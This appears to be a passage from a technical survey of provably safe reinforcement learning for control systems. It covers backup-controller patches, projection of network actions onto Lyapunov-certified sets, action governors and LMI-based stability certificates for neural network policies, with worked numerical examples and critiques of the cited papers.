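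The backup steers towards a scaled-down copy of the state at which it took over. It has its own gain and an ellipsoid, which the papers call a patch, centred on that point. The contraction factor determines the number of steps. If the squared distance to the patch's centre, measured with the backup's Lyapunov matrix, shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step, it falls from 1 to below 0.1 in 11 steps. On a walking robot, Cao and colleagues used ε = 0.65 and kept the backup in control for 10 steps.

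Their theorem for the backup contains no action LMI, so the LMIs in the 2024 design bound the gain's part of the learned policy but not the commands of the controller that replaces it. Mao and colleagues added the missing LMI in 2025 and let the solver choose T instead of fixing a ball of actions. The choice of T matters for their walking robot, whose limits are 10 for each of the three linear accelerations and 20 for each of the three angular ones. A ball within these limits has a radius of at most 10 and leaves out half of each angular range, while an ellipsoid can cover all of it.

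### How the patch theorem works

Mao and colleagues start from safety limits on the state x of the form |Cx| < c, one for each row of C. The learned policy may act only in a smaller region, |Cx| < ηc, where η is less than 1. The buffer zone between the two limits allows for computation time, communication delays, the sampling interval and slow actuators. When the state leaves the smaller region, the backup takes over.

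The backup first updates the linear model so that A and B describe the plant near the current state x(k). For the robot, A depends on the body's roll, pitch and yaw. The backup then sets the patch's centre to x* = χx(k), with χ between 0 and 1, and solves a set of LMIs for a new gain F and Lyapunov matrix P. The set consists of the shrinkage LMI, the action LMI, the limits on states and commands, and a condition on the starting state. The backup then applies the command u = F(x − x*).

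The patch is the region |C(x − x*)| < θc, and the LMIs place the ellipsoid inside it. Three inequalities connect the chosen numbers:

- θ + χη < 1 keeps the patch within the safety limits.
- (1 − χ)η < θ puts the starting state inside the patch.
- (1 + 1/φ)κ/(1 − α) < (1 − χ)²η²/θ² ensures that the state returns to the learned policy's region.

The left side of the last inequality is the level at which V settles under a mismatch bounded by κ. The right side is a level of V below which every state satisfies |Cx| < ηc. Since V settles strictly below the right side, the state satisfies |Cx| < ηc after finitely many steps.

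In an example with the one-state plant, the safety limit is 0.5, η = 0.4, χ = 0.25 and θ = 0.8. The backup takes over at x = 0.2, its centre is 0.05, and the patch reaches from −0.35 to 0.45. With the gain −0.4, the commands in the patch are at most 0.16, within the actuator's limit of 0.2. The state moves from 0.2 to 0.18 and then to 0.164. Without a steady command, the plant drifts by 0.01 per step at the centre, and the state would settle at 0.1 instead of 0.05 if the backup stayed in control. With α = 0.81 and φ = 0.25, the third inequality allows a mismatch of about 0.029, and the drift is about a third of that.

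In the algorithm of Mao and colleagues, the learned policy regains control as soon as the state is back in its region, which takes one step in this example. The policy may then immediately push the state out again, so control can alternate between the policy and the backup. The 2024 design avoids this by keeping the backup in control for a set time.

Both designs also use the backup's commands as training examples, though the safety proof does not depend on this. In 2024, Cao and colleagues replaced the network's recorded command with the difference between the backup's command and Fx. The network cannot reproduce this difference if it exceeds m. Mao and colleagues kept the backup's examples in a separate store and drew more of them as V rose.

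### Testing the patch conditions

The settings Mao and colleagues report for their robots violate the paper's own inequalities. For the real robot they list η = 0.6, θ = 0.3 and χ = 0.3, so the second inequality requires 0.42 to be less than 0.3. For the simulated robot, with χ = 0.15, it requires 0.51 to be less than 0.3. Elsewhere they give η = 0.3 for the real robot's learned policy. This satisfies the second inequality but violates the third, where the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.49.

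The condition on the starting state also restricts the learned policy more than the proof requires. It applies to x(k) itself, although the proof needs only the error x(k) − x*, which is smaller by the factor 1 − χ, and it contains the number of state variables n. For a limit c on a single state variable, the LMIs require the corresponding diagonal entry of Q to be below θ²c² and, at the moment of the switch, above nη²c². Both can hold only if √n·η < θ. For the robot's ten state variables, η must therefore be less than about 0.32θ, which confines the learned policy to less than a third of each limit. With η = 0.6 and θ = 0.3, the entry would have to be below 0.09c² and above 3.6c². No matrix satisfies this, so the robots' gains must have come from other values or other conditions. Applying the exact condition to the error would remove the restriction.

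The theorem also assumes that the LMIs have a solution at every state where the backup takes over. A designer can test many such states in advance, but the design includes no proof that a solution exists at all of them. Mao and colleagues' Python listing for the computation omits the action LMI, so T has no connection to the gain. Their MATLAB listing includes this LMI, and anyone who uses the Python version has to add it to bound the commands.

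### The learned policy's own command

The patch theorem does not cover commands that the learned policy sends while it is in control. Mao and colleagues call a learned policy safe only if its commands respect the action limits, but their switching rule passes these commands on unchanged, so a tanh output or a clipping step has to enforce the limits. If the policy is a residual policy, as in some of their tests, the limits must apply to the sum of the learned term and the gain's command.

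The backup needs this limit too. The proof assumes the backup takes over exactly on the boundary |Cx| = ηc, but with sampled measurements the state will usually have passed it by then. In the one-state example, a learned policy near x = 0.2 can command +0.2, the actuator's maximum, and send the state to 0.44. The ellipsoid can reach at most 0.4 from its centre, so the condition on the starting state has no solution and the solver finds no gain. If the learned policy may command at most 0.1, the state reaches only 0.34 and the LMIs have a solution. The ellipsoid around the new centre, 0.085, then ends at 0.485, which is within the safety limit. The buffer zone therefore has to be as wide as the largest move the learned policy can cause in one step, including any mismatch and delay.

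The same applies to the threshold ε in the 2024 design. The backup takes over when V ≥ ε, but the proof that its patch fits inside the ellipsoid uses V ≤ ε. Both conditions hold only when V = ε.

### When the mismatch exceeds its bound

Everything the backup guarantees rests on the assumption that h′Ph stays at or below κ, for each new P that the solver returns. Mao and colleagues set κ to 0.01 for the real robot and 0.0008 for the simulated one. When their estimate of the mismatch exceeds κ, the backup adds a compensating command,

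(B′B + λI)⁻¹B′(x − x̂),

where x̂ is the state that the model predicted and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse well defined.

As printed, this formula has the wrong sign. The difference x − x̂ is the mismatch, so adding a command that produces the same effect doubles the disturbance if it persists. With B = 1 and a mismatch of 0.05, the formula adds about 0.05 where it should subtract it. The printed estimate of the mismatch also wrongly adds the effect of the previous command instead of subtracting it.

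Even with the sign corrected, the certified bound covers only F(x − x*), not the compensation. Suppose the one-state plant runs under the gain −0.4 alone, with the certified interval |x| ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.5 the gain already uses the actuator's full range of 0.2. If a mismatch of 0.12 pushes the state outward, the compensated command is −0.32, but the actuator still delivers only −0.2. The compensation therefore has no effect, and the state moves to 0.52, outside the certified interval.

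A designer could reserve part of the actuator's range for the compensation. With 0.05 reserved, the gain is certified for |x| ≤ 0.375, and the loop tolerates a steady mismatch of 0.125 instead of 0.1. But the compensation is based on the mismatch measured at the previous step. If the mismatch reverses direction, the compensation adds to it, and together they can push the state by twice the mismatch. From the edge of the certified range, the gain brings the state to 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.075, so the tolerance falls to 0.0375. A proof that covers every sequence of disturbances would have to use 0.0375.

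The robot's commands are accelerations, which change its velocities within one time step but not its height or its angles, so compensation cannot directly cancel a mismatch in those four state variables. The accelerations are also limited to 10 metres per second squared. With a time step of 1/30 second, compensating for a kick that changes the forward velocity by 0.5 metres per second would require about 15 metres per second squared.

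### Mixing the commands smoothly

A sudden switch can also hinder learning. While the backup is in control, the plant's motion does not depend on the network's output, so the program gets little information on how to improve the network. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a weighted average:

u = (1 − λ)v + λFx.

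Here v is the learned policy's whole command, and the weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. If d is a safety margin that falls from 1 to 0 over the same distance, the weight is

λ = (e^(p(1−d)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

A larger p delays the safe command's influence until closer to the boundary. Halfway to the boundary, at d = 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 but 0.08 for p = 5.

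If the set of allowed actions is convex, as a box or an ellipsoid is, any weighted average of two allowed commands is also allowed, whereas their sum in a residual policy may not be. The learned policy and the gain can therefore each use the actuator's full range. The gain's command Fx must still respect the limits, which the action LMI can guarantee for states inside the ellipsoid.

Whether the state stays in the ellipsoid depends on p. Suppose the learned policy in the one-state plant always pushes outward with the full 0.2, and let d = 1 − V. With p = 1, the next state never exceeds 0.497 from any starting point in |x| ≤ 0.5, so the interval is invariant whatever the network does. With p = 5, a state of 0.45 moves to 0.595, outside the interval. Cao and colleagues can leave a buffer by placing the boundary of the margin inside the ellipsoid, and they set λ to 1 when the monitor detects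 an imminent violation. A second small network, trained for a higher reward, chooses p between two fixed limits, so a proof for the one-state plant would have to hold at the upper limit.

The weight λ has a probabilistic motivation. If the safety margin of the mixed command changes linearly with λ, a formula gives the smallest λ that keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen level. The formula depends on the mean and spread of the learned policy's margin, which are hard to estimate during learning, so Cao and colleagues use it only as a guide to the shape of λ. The probability bound is therefore not guaranteed for the weight they implement. The mixture does reduce random exploration near the boundary. At λ = 0.6, the standard deviation of the executed command is 40 percent of the learned policy's.

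### Noise without a bound

The proofs so far assume bounded disturbances. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded region is invariant with certainty. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, therefore require only that a state in the safe set stays in it at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume a linear plant with unknown A and B and compute the safe controller directly from measured data. Among the controllers the data allow, they look for one that keeps the variance of safety violations small, since a controller that is safe only on average may still violate the limits often.

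Esmaeili and colleagues use the convex hull of several ellipsoids as the safe set, with a safe controller that varies across the set. The hull can be much larger than any single ellipsoid. For example, the state (1.1, 1.1) lies outside both x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1 and x₁² + x₂²/4 ≤ 1, but it lies in their convex hull. At each time step, a one-variable optimization sets how much the learned controller and the safe one contribute to the command. They chose this blending over a safety filter that corrects one action at a time, because such corrections can drive the plant to an undesired equilibrium.

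To turn a probability into a constraint a solver can handle, the method tightens each limit by a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. For a 5 percent risk, the multiple is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4, which keeps the risk within 5 percent for any noise distribution with the same variance. The noise is assumed to be Gaussian, for which 1.65 would suffice, so the constraint excludes more of the safe set than necessary.

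The one-step guarantee also weakens over time. Esmaeili and colleagues write that the state is in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε at every time. But their one-step condition applies only to states inside the set, so it does not ensure that the state will return after leaving. On its own, the condition guarantees only a probability of (1 − ε)ᵗ that the state is in the set after t steps. With a risk of 1 percent per step, that is about 37 percent after 100 steps.

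## Proofs for a network whose output is projected onto a certified set

Projection replaces the network's command with the nearest one that is certain to lower a Lyapunov function, whereas a backup controller discards the command entirely. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for Lyapunov functions that come from an LMI in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*. They solve the LMI once, before training, for a gain F and a Lyapunov matrix P. At each state x, they define the set U(x) of actions that make V(x) = x′Px fall fast enough under the worst disturbance the model allows. The policy applies the action in U(x) closest to the one the network proposes. The guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds from the first training step.

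### Which actions qualify

Donti and colleagues work in continuous time with the model

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|,

where |·| is the length of a vector and w stands for disturbances and model mismatch. Apart from the limit on its length, w may depend on x and u in any way, so the model covers many nonlinear plants. Instead of a contraction factor per step, the proof uses a decay rate δ and requires dV/dt ≤ −δV.

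V changes at the rate 2x′P(Ax + Bu) + 2x′PGw. The last term is largest when w points in the direction of G′Px and has its full permitted length. An action u therefore belongs to U(x) if

2x′PBu + 2|G′Px|·|Cx + Du| ≤ −x′(2PA + δP)x.

The published theorem divides this inequality by 2|G′Px|, which fails at states where that number is zero. The undivided form works everywhere.

Projection requires U(x) to have at least one member, and the LMI provides it. For any positive μ, the cross term satisfies 2x′PGw ≤ μx′PGG′Px + |w|²/μ, by the same splitting as for the model mismatch in the discrete-time proof. Under the rule u = Fx, the length of w is at most |(C + DF)x|. Substituting this bound, multiplying by Q = P⁻¹ from both sides and taking a Schur complement gives

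[ AQ + QA′ + BR + R′B′ + δQ + μGG′, (CQ + DR)′ ; CQ + DR, −μI ] ⪯ 0,

where R = FQ and ⪯ 0 means that the negative of the matrix is positive semidefinite. If Q, R and μ satisfy this LMI, the command Fx lowers V at the required rate at every state and under every permitted disturbance. So U(x) always contains Fx. It is also convex, which makes the nearest member unique.

The limit on w often comes from linearizing a nonlinear plant, in which case it holds only near the target. Donti and colleagues then start the plant inside an ellipsoid x′Px ≤ c that lies within the region where the limit holds. Since V falls, the state never leaves this ellipsoid.

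### Half-spaces, cones and ellipsoids

If the limit on the disturbance does not depend on the action (D = 0), U(x) is a half-space η′u ≤ ζ, with

η = 2B′Px, ζ = −x′(2PA + δP)x − 2|G′Px|·|Cx|.

The nearest member to a proposal û is

u = û − max(0, (η′û − ζ)/(η′η)) η.

Neural networks already use max(0, ·), called ReLU, so this projection takes about as much computation as a small extra layer. At states where η = 0, such as the target, the action has no immediate effect on V. Every action is then in the certified set, because Fx is, and the program has to skip the division.

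Take a plant with two states and two actions, dx/dt = 0.5x + u + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1|x|. With P = I, the gain F = −I satisfies the LMI for δ = 0.8 and μ = 0.1. At x = (0.6, 0.8) the half-space is

1.2u₁ + 1.6u₂ ≤ −2.

Suppose the network outputs (1, −1). The left side is then −0.4, which is 1.6 too high. Since η′η = 4, the projection subtracts 0.4η = (0.48, 0.64), giving (0.52, −1.64), for which the left side is −2. The gain alone would have produced (−0.6, −0.8), which also lies on the boundary.

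When larger commands can cause larger disturbances (D ≠ 0), the condition on u becomes a second-order cone constraint, which requires that the length of one linear expression in u not exceed another linear expression. Suppose the limit in the example is |w| ≤ |0.1x + 0.5u|. The command (20, −40) lowers V at a rate of 40, but it permits a disturbance that raises V at a rate of almost 45, so it no longer satisfies the condition. Projection onto the set of commands that do satisfy it generally has no closed-form solution, and Donti and colleagues wrote an iterative solver for it. For a plant that varies within a family of linear models, they use one half-space for each model at the corners of the family and solve a quadratic program to project onto the intersection of the half-spaces.

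The third shape, an ellipsoid, comes from H∞ control, which limits how strongly disturbances can raise a cost. The state and action do not limit the disturbance here; only its total energy must be finite. With positive definite weights W_x and W_u for the cost, the requirement is

dV/dt + δV + σ(x′W_x x + u′W_u u − γ²|w|²) ≤ 0.

Integrating over time shows that the accumulated cost is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance, plus V(x₀)/σ for the starting state x₀. The worst disturbance is w = G′Px/(σγ²), and inserting it gives

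u′(σW_u)u + 2(B′Px)′u + r ≤ 0,

where r = x′(PA + A′P + δP + σW_x + PGG′P/(σγ²))x. The theorem as printed omits σ and is correct only for σ = 1, but the derivation below it includes σ. Completing the square turns the condition into (u − v)′M(u − v) ≤ 1, an ellipsoid with

centre v = −(σW_u)⁻¹B′Px and shape M = σW_u/(v′σW_u v − r).

For the example plant with P = 3I, δ = 1, σ = 1, γ = 3 and both weights equal to I, the set is a disc with centre −3x and radius |x|. At x = (0.6, 0.8) the centre is (−1.8, −2.4), and projection moves the proposed action (1, −1) to (−0.91, −1.95). This condition alone does not keep the state in a fixed ellipsoid, because V may rise while the disturbance is large.

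An iterative solver that stops early may return an action just outside the ellipsoid. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) avoid this by starting at the centre and choosing step sizes for which no step can leave the ellipsoid, so the solver can stop after any number of steps. They also prove a bound on the distance to the exact projection, but it can be loose. For the disc above, with the smallest permitted penalty weight and the largest permitted step size, the first iteration reaches the exact projection, but the bound is still about 0.74 after ten iterations.

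### Adding the actuator limits

A half-space is unbounded, so projecting onto it ensures stability but does not limit the size of the command. In the example with D = 0, the command (20, −40) satisfies the condition, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

A large command can even destabilize the plant when a computer holds each command for a fixed time. Suppose the computer holds (20, −40) for 0.05 seconds, the time step in Donti and colleagues' cart-pole simulation. Without any disturbance, the state moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (1.63, −1.21). V starts at 1 and falls at first, but the state overshoots the target and V ends at 4.1.

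A discrete-time condition rules out such overshoots because it applies to the state at the end of the step. If every nonzero action affects the next state, the actions with (Ax + Bu)′P(Ax + Bu) ≤ αx′Px form a bounded set. Findeisen and colleagues use a similar condition for a drone, where the accelerations that keep the next position and velocity in a safe ellipsoid form an ellipse. The set may still extend beyond the actuator's range. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with α = 0.81, the set at x = 0.5 runs from −1.05 to −0.15, but the actuator can only deliver actions between −0.2 and 0.2.

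The designer therefore has to add the action box to the constraints that define the certified set, because clipping the command after the projection is not enough. If each command in the two-action example must lie between −1 and 1, clipping turns (0.52, −1.64) into (0.52, −1). The left side of the condition rises to −0.98, and under the worst disturbance V increases at a rate of 0.22. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) states the general rule that the constraint on V must use the input actually applied.

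Projecting onto the intersection of the half-space and the box gives (−0.33, −1), which satisfies both. In general, this requires solving a quadratic program. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a closed formula for several linear constraints, but it works only when there are at least as many action components as constraint rows. A box already has one row per component, so adding the half-space gives one row too many. The formula and the projection layer in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) also require that some action satisfies all the constraints.

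That assumption can fail. At x = (0.9, 1.2) the half-space is 1.8u₁ + 2.4u₂ ≤ −4.5, but the lowest value of the left side within the box is −4.2, at (−1, −1). The certified linear action (−0.9, −1.2) lies in the half-space but outside the box. The program could allow a slower decrease here, since (−1, −1) still lowers V at a rate of at least 0.67V. Beyond a distance of about 2.3 from the target in the same direction, no command in the box can keep V from rising under the worst disturbance.

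The LMI that bounds the linear commands removes this conflict inside its ellipsoid. There, Fx lies in both the box and U(x), so the two sets always intersect. In the example, the gain F = −I keeps each command within 1 when |x| ≤ 1. A designer who has already solved for F and P without the action LMI can still find a safe region by shrinking the ellipsoid to x′Px ≤ c, where c is the smallest of the ratios mᵢ²/(fᵢQfᵢ′), mᵢ is the limit on command i and fᵢ is row i of F. Including the LMI from the start lets the solver search for a gain that makes this region large.

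The ellipsoids from H∞ control need the same check. In the example, the disc at x = (0.6, 0.8) does not intersect the box, because every action in the disc has length at least 2 and actions in the box have length at most about 1.41.

The intersection can be nonempty even if it does not contain Fx. In the one-state plant, the gain −0.4 keeps the action within the actuator limit of 0.2 only up to |x| = 0.5. Some action within the limit meets the condition with α = 0.81 up to |x| = 0.67, so a projected policy could operate over a wider interval than the gain.

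### Gradients that disappear

Min and Azizan prove that a sufficiently large network followed by a projection onto convex sets can approximate any policy whose actions lie in those sets. Training is the difficult part, because the learning program has to compute how the executed action changes when the network's proposed action changes.

In the two-action example, the proposals (1, −1) and (1.6, −0.2) both become (0.52, −1.64), because they differ only along η. For a proposal outside the half-space, the derivative of the projection is I − ηη′/(η′η), which removes the gradient's component along η. With a single action the derivative is zero, and the program gets no signal to move the proposal into the set, even if the best action lies there. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed this on a pendulum with one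 action. Two of ten training runs with projection failed to converge, compared with one of ten without any safeguard. The difference is small, but they attribute the failures with projection to a total loss of the gradient, which follows from the zero derivative.

A program can avoid differentiating through the projection by treating it as part of the plant. A second network, the critic, then learns what long-run reward each proposal earns. A perfect critic would give the same value to all proposals that differ only along η, so its gradient in that direction would also be zero. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, point out that an imperfect critic may still have a nonzero gradient there. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same with both approaches. In their tests with deterministic policies, several runs that differentiated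 through the projection failed to converge, whereas the runs that treated it as part of the plant converged. For algorithms that sample actions at random and estimate only the value of each state, the two approaches make identical updates.

A common remedy adds the squared distance |û − u|² to the training loss. For the proposal (1, −1), the gradient of this term is (0.96, 1.28), which points along η and so restores the missing component. The term is zero once the proposal reaches the boundary, so it cannot move proposals into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a separate critic that predicts all future corrections. The critic worked better than the distance term on a pendulum, a quadrotor and an energy system, but the distance term worked better in a navigation task, where the best actions usually lie at the boundary. With the better of the two remedies for each task,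 differentiating through the projection performed at least as well as treating the projection as part of the plant and penalizing corrections, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

Findeisen and colleagues trained a drone policy to imitate an expert controller, with an added term that compares the policy's proposal directly with the expert's action. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when they trained it through the projection layer, and in 60 when they added the layer after training. With more data the order reversed. Training through the layer gave 90 successful flights, then 96 as the data increased again, while adding it afterwards gave 102 both times. In one flight with the layer added afterwards, the corrections brought the drone to rest. Its measurements then stopped changing, so it kept receiving a command of zero and never reached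 the goal, although its action was safe at every step.

Other mappings send different proposals to different actions. Walter and colleagues tested one called a ray mask, which moves each proposal towards the centre of the allowed set in proportion to the set's extent in that direction. No component of the gradient disappears, but the mask also changes proposals that were already safe. On a quadrotor, where a return closer to zero is better, training without a safeguard reached −157, the ray mask −251 and plain projection −333. With the distance term added, projection matched training without a safeguard. A ray mask needs a bounded set, so a designer would first have to intersect the half-space with the action box.

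In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen use a simpler mapping for sets with one lower and one upper bound per action. They rescale the network's output from [−1, 1] to the interval allowed at the current state. In the one-state plant at x = 0.5, the combined limits allow commands from −0.2 to −0.15, so an output of 0 would become −0.175. For several actions, this method can use only a box inside the certified set.

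### Action governors

An action governor also replaces a proposed command with the nearest admissible one, but it only requires the state to remain safe. In *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) require the command to respect the actuator limits and keep the next state in a safe set under every permitted disturbance. They compute this set in advance by starting from all states that satisfy the safety limits and repeatedly discarding those from which no command within the actuator limits is certain to lead into the remaining set.

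For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.2 and a safety limit of |x| ≤ 1.5, the bound on |x| shrinks to 1.42 after one round, then to 1.35, and approaches 1. Stopping after k rounds guarantees safety for only k steps. From any state in the limiting interval, some available command keeps the next state in the interval, so the governor always has an admissible action. This interval is twice as long as the one certified for the gain −0.4. The safe set can also be a union of several polyhedra, so it can surround an obstacle, which a single ellipsoid cannot do.

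However, the governor does not make the state approach the target. At x = 0.9 it accepts any command between −0.2 and −0.08, and a command of −0.08 moves the state outward to 1. Whether the state returns therefore depends on the policy that proposes the commands, whereas the projection of Donti and colleagues enforces the return whatever the policy proposes.

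## Proofs that cover the neural network itself

Projections and backup controllers work with any network, because their proofs treat its output as unknown. After training, however, the designer knows the network's weights and can use them in an LMI to prove that the plant stays in an ellipsoid under this particular network, whose commands then reach the actuator unchanged. The proof is difficult because each neuron applies a nonlinear activation function, such as tanh or ReLU, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The rest of the network is linear, apart from constant offsets.

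### One quadratic inequality per neuron

Let z be a neuron's input and y = tanh(z) its output. The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line y = z, so

y(z − y) ≥ 0

for every input. ReLU satisfies the same inequality, which engineers call a sector constraint with slopes 0 and 1. The proof uses only this inequality and therefore covers every function in the sector. If the designer knows that |z| never exceeds some z̄, the sector can be narrower. On this range tanh lies between the lines with slopes s = tanh(z̄)/z̄ and 1, so

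(y − sz)(z − y) ≥ 0.

For z̄ = 1.5, s is about 0.6.

A slope constraint relates a neuron's outputs at two input values. If the inputs differ by Δz and the outputs by Δy, then Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0 for both tanh and ReLU. Slope constraints are suited to bounding the distance between two outputs or two trajectories. Proofs that the state approaches a known target can use sector constraints instead.

With the neuron in the loop, the Lyapunov function has to fall only for those pairs of x and y that satisfy the constraint. The S-procedure turns such a conditional requirement into an LMI. Suppose that a quadratic form q₀ must be negative at every nonzero point where another quadratic form q₁ is at least zero. It is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 such that

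q₀ + λq₁ < 0

at every nonzero point, because wherever λq₁ is at least zero, q₀ must be negative. The matrix of the sum is linear in λ. With a single constraint the S-procedure loses nothing: if q₁ is positive somewhere and the requirement is true, a suitable λ exists. With several constraints the designer adds one term λᵢqᵢ for each, and the condition is still sufficient, but some true requirements have no solution.

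### A single tanh neuron

Let the policy u = −0.2 tanh(2x) control the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. With V = px² and y = tanh(2x), V changes in one step by p(1.2x − 0.2y)² − px². Adding λ(y − 2sx)(2x − y) and collecting terms gives a quadratic form in x and y. It is negative exactly when the matrix

[ 0.44p − 4sλ, (1 + s)λ − 0.24p ; (1 + s)λ − 0.24p, 0.04p − λ ]

is negative definite.

With s = 0 there is no solution, because the top-left entry is 0.44p, which is positive. This sector includes y = 0, a neuron that never responds, and the plant is unstable without control. If |2x| ≤ 1.5, the designer can use s = 0.6. Then λ = p/2 gives the rows (−0.76p, 0.56p) and (0.56p, −0.46p). The diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is 0.036p², so the matrix is negative definite and V decreases from every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.75. With p = 1/0.75², this interval is the set V ≤ 1. A state that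 starts in this interval therefore never leaves it, and the assumption |2x| ≤ 1.5 holds at every later step.

The LMI has a solution for every s above 0.5, which extends the certified interval to just under |x| = 0.957. At that point the command balances the plant's growth, and beyond it the state moves outward, so no larger interval could be certified in this example. The gain −0.4 has the same slope at the target as the network, but its command reaches the actuator limit of 0.2 at |x| = 0.5, while the network's command flattens out and stays below 0.2 everywhere.

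### Many neurons

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended this method to networks with several layers. If the target is at zero and the network has no offsets, their condition is

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − sᵢzᵢ)(zᵢ − yᵢ) < 0,

where the sum runs over all neurons. Each input zᵢ is a weighted sum of states or of outputs from the previous layer, and the command is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. The left side is therefore a quadratic form in the state and all the neurons' outputs. Since the weights are known, its matrix is linear in P and the λ's, and the substitution R = FQ is unnecessary.

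A second set of LMIs keeps the first-layer inputs within the ranges where the sectors are valid. For a neuron with weights Wᵢ, the condition is WᵢQWᵢ′ ≤ z̄ᵢ², the same test as for a limit on the state. These ranges determine those in later layers. For example, if every first-layer input lies within ±0.1, so does every output, and a second-layer neuron whose incoming weights have magnitudes summing to 3 has an input within ±0.3. Narrow ranges give narrow sectors but also confine the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues try several ranges and keep the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

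Yin and colleagues tested the method on two policies with 64 tanh neurons each, trained by reinforcement learning. For the policy that balances a pendulum, the LMI covers the pendulum's nonlinearity with one more sector, since θ − sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ for angles up to 0.73 radians. It covers the saturation of the motor in the same way. The other policy steers a car at 28 metres per second, with a 10 percent allowance for uncertainty in the steering. The LMI for the car had a solution for first-layer ranges up to ±0.67. This limit rose to ±1.4 when they added a constraint that links each neuron's behaviour at successive time steps.

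At a range of ±0.6, the added constraint raised the determinant of the inverse Lyapunov matrix from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the ellipsoid became about 1.9 times as large. Yin and colleagues call the volume proportional to the determinant itself, which would make the increase 3.4 times. The constraint also adds 64 variables to the Lyapunov function, one for each neuron.

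### Bounds on the command

The ranges of the neurons also bound the command. If the inputs to the last tanh layer lie within ±0.3 and the magnitudes of the output weights add up to 2, the command's magnitude is at most 2 tanh(0.3), or about 0.58.

Another bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the commands at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. If the policy π satisfies π(0) = 0, then |π(x)| ≤ L|x|. The farthest point of the safe state ellipsoid is √λmax(Q) from the centre, where λmax(Q) is the largest eigenvalue of Q. Therefore

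|u| ≤ L√λmax(Q)

for every state in the ellipsoid. With L = 10 and λmax(Q) = 0.64, the command is at most 8. If π(0) is not zero, its length has to be added.

This bound can be loose. For the single neuron, L = 0.4 and Q = 0.5625 give 0.3, although the largest command over the interval is 0.18. Long, thin ellipsoids also loosen the bound. In the reactor with Q = diag(4, 1), a network that responds only to the core temperature with L = 1 gets a bound of 2, because the ellipse reaches 2 along the wall's axis. The command never exceeds 1, because the core's deviation never exceeds 1. Measuring distances between states with x′Px instead would remove the looseness caused by the ellipsoid's shape.

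A tanh output layer scaled to the actuator limit, as in the residual policy, bounds the command at every state and for any weights, but this bound does not show how the state will behave. The policies −0.2 tanh(2x) and +0.2 tanh(2x) have the same limit and the same Lipschitz constant, yet the first returns the plant to its target from any state within 0.957 of zero, while the second drives it away from every state except zero. The first policy also fails from x = 1.2, where the next state is 1.24, farther from the target.

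### Computing a Lipschitz constant

A quick upper bound on L is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a tighter one from slope constraints and the S-procedure. For a network W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, where φ applies tanh or ReLU to each entry, the condition is

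[ −ρI, W₀′Λ ; ΛW₀, W₁′W₁ − 2Λ ] ⪯ 0.

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. If the LMI holds, √ρ is a Lipschitz constant, and a solver can minimize ρ.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of √2 × √2 = 2, while the LMI with Λ = I holds for ρ = 1 and so gives the exact value.

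The theorem that Fazlyab and colleagues published also allows off-diagonal entries in Λ that couple pairs of neurons, but it is false when those entries are included. In the example, let Λ have rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Then W₀′Λ and W₁′W₁ − 2Λ are both zero, so the inequality holds for every positive ρ, which would mean f is constant. The coupling terms rely on the difference between two neurons also obeying the slope limits, which fails when one neuron responds to a change and the other does not. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the fully coupled version gives values very close to a lower bound on L, but these values are not guaranteed upper bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem with a diagonal matrix, which makes it valid.

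A Lipschitz constant can also prove stability if the loop is already stable without the network. Suppose the gain −0.4 controls the one-state plant and a network adds a command v with |v| ≤ L|x|. Then |x⁺| ≤ (0.8 + L)|x|, so the loop is stable for any L below 0.2. If the network is the only controller, no Lipschitz constant is enough, because v = 0 satisfies every such bound and leaves this plant unstable.

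### Certifying a policy while it learns

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, used lower and upper limits on the policy's slopes (how fast each command changes with each measurement) rather than its weights. Each pair of limits gives one quadratic inequality for the S-procedure. If the resulting LMI has a solution, the accumulated energy of the state is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the exploration noise. This certificate stays valid while the weights change, as long as the slopes stay within their limits. The plant's linear part must be stable without the learned policy, so an unstable plant first needs an ordinary controller.

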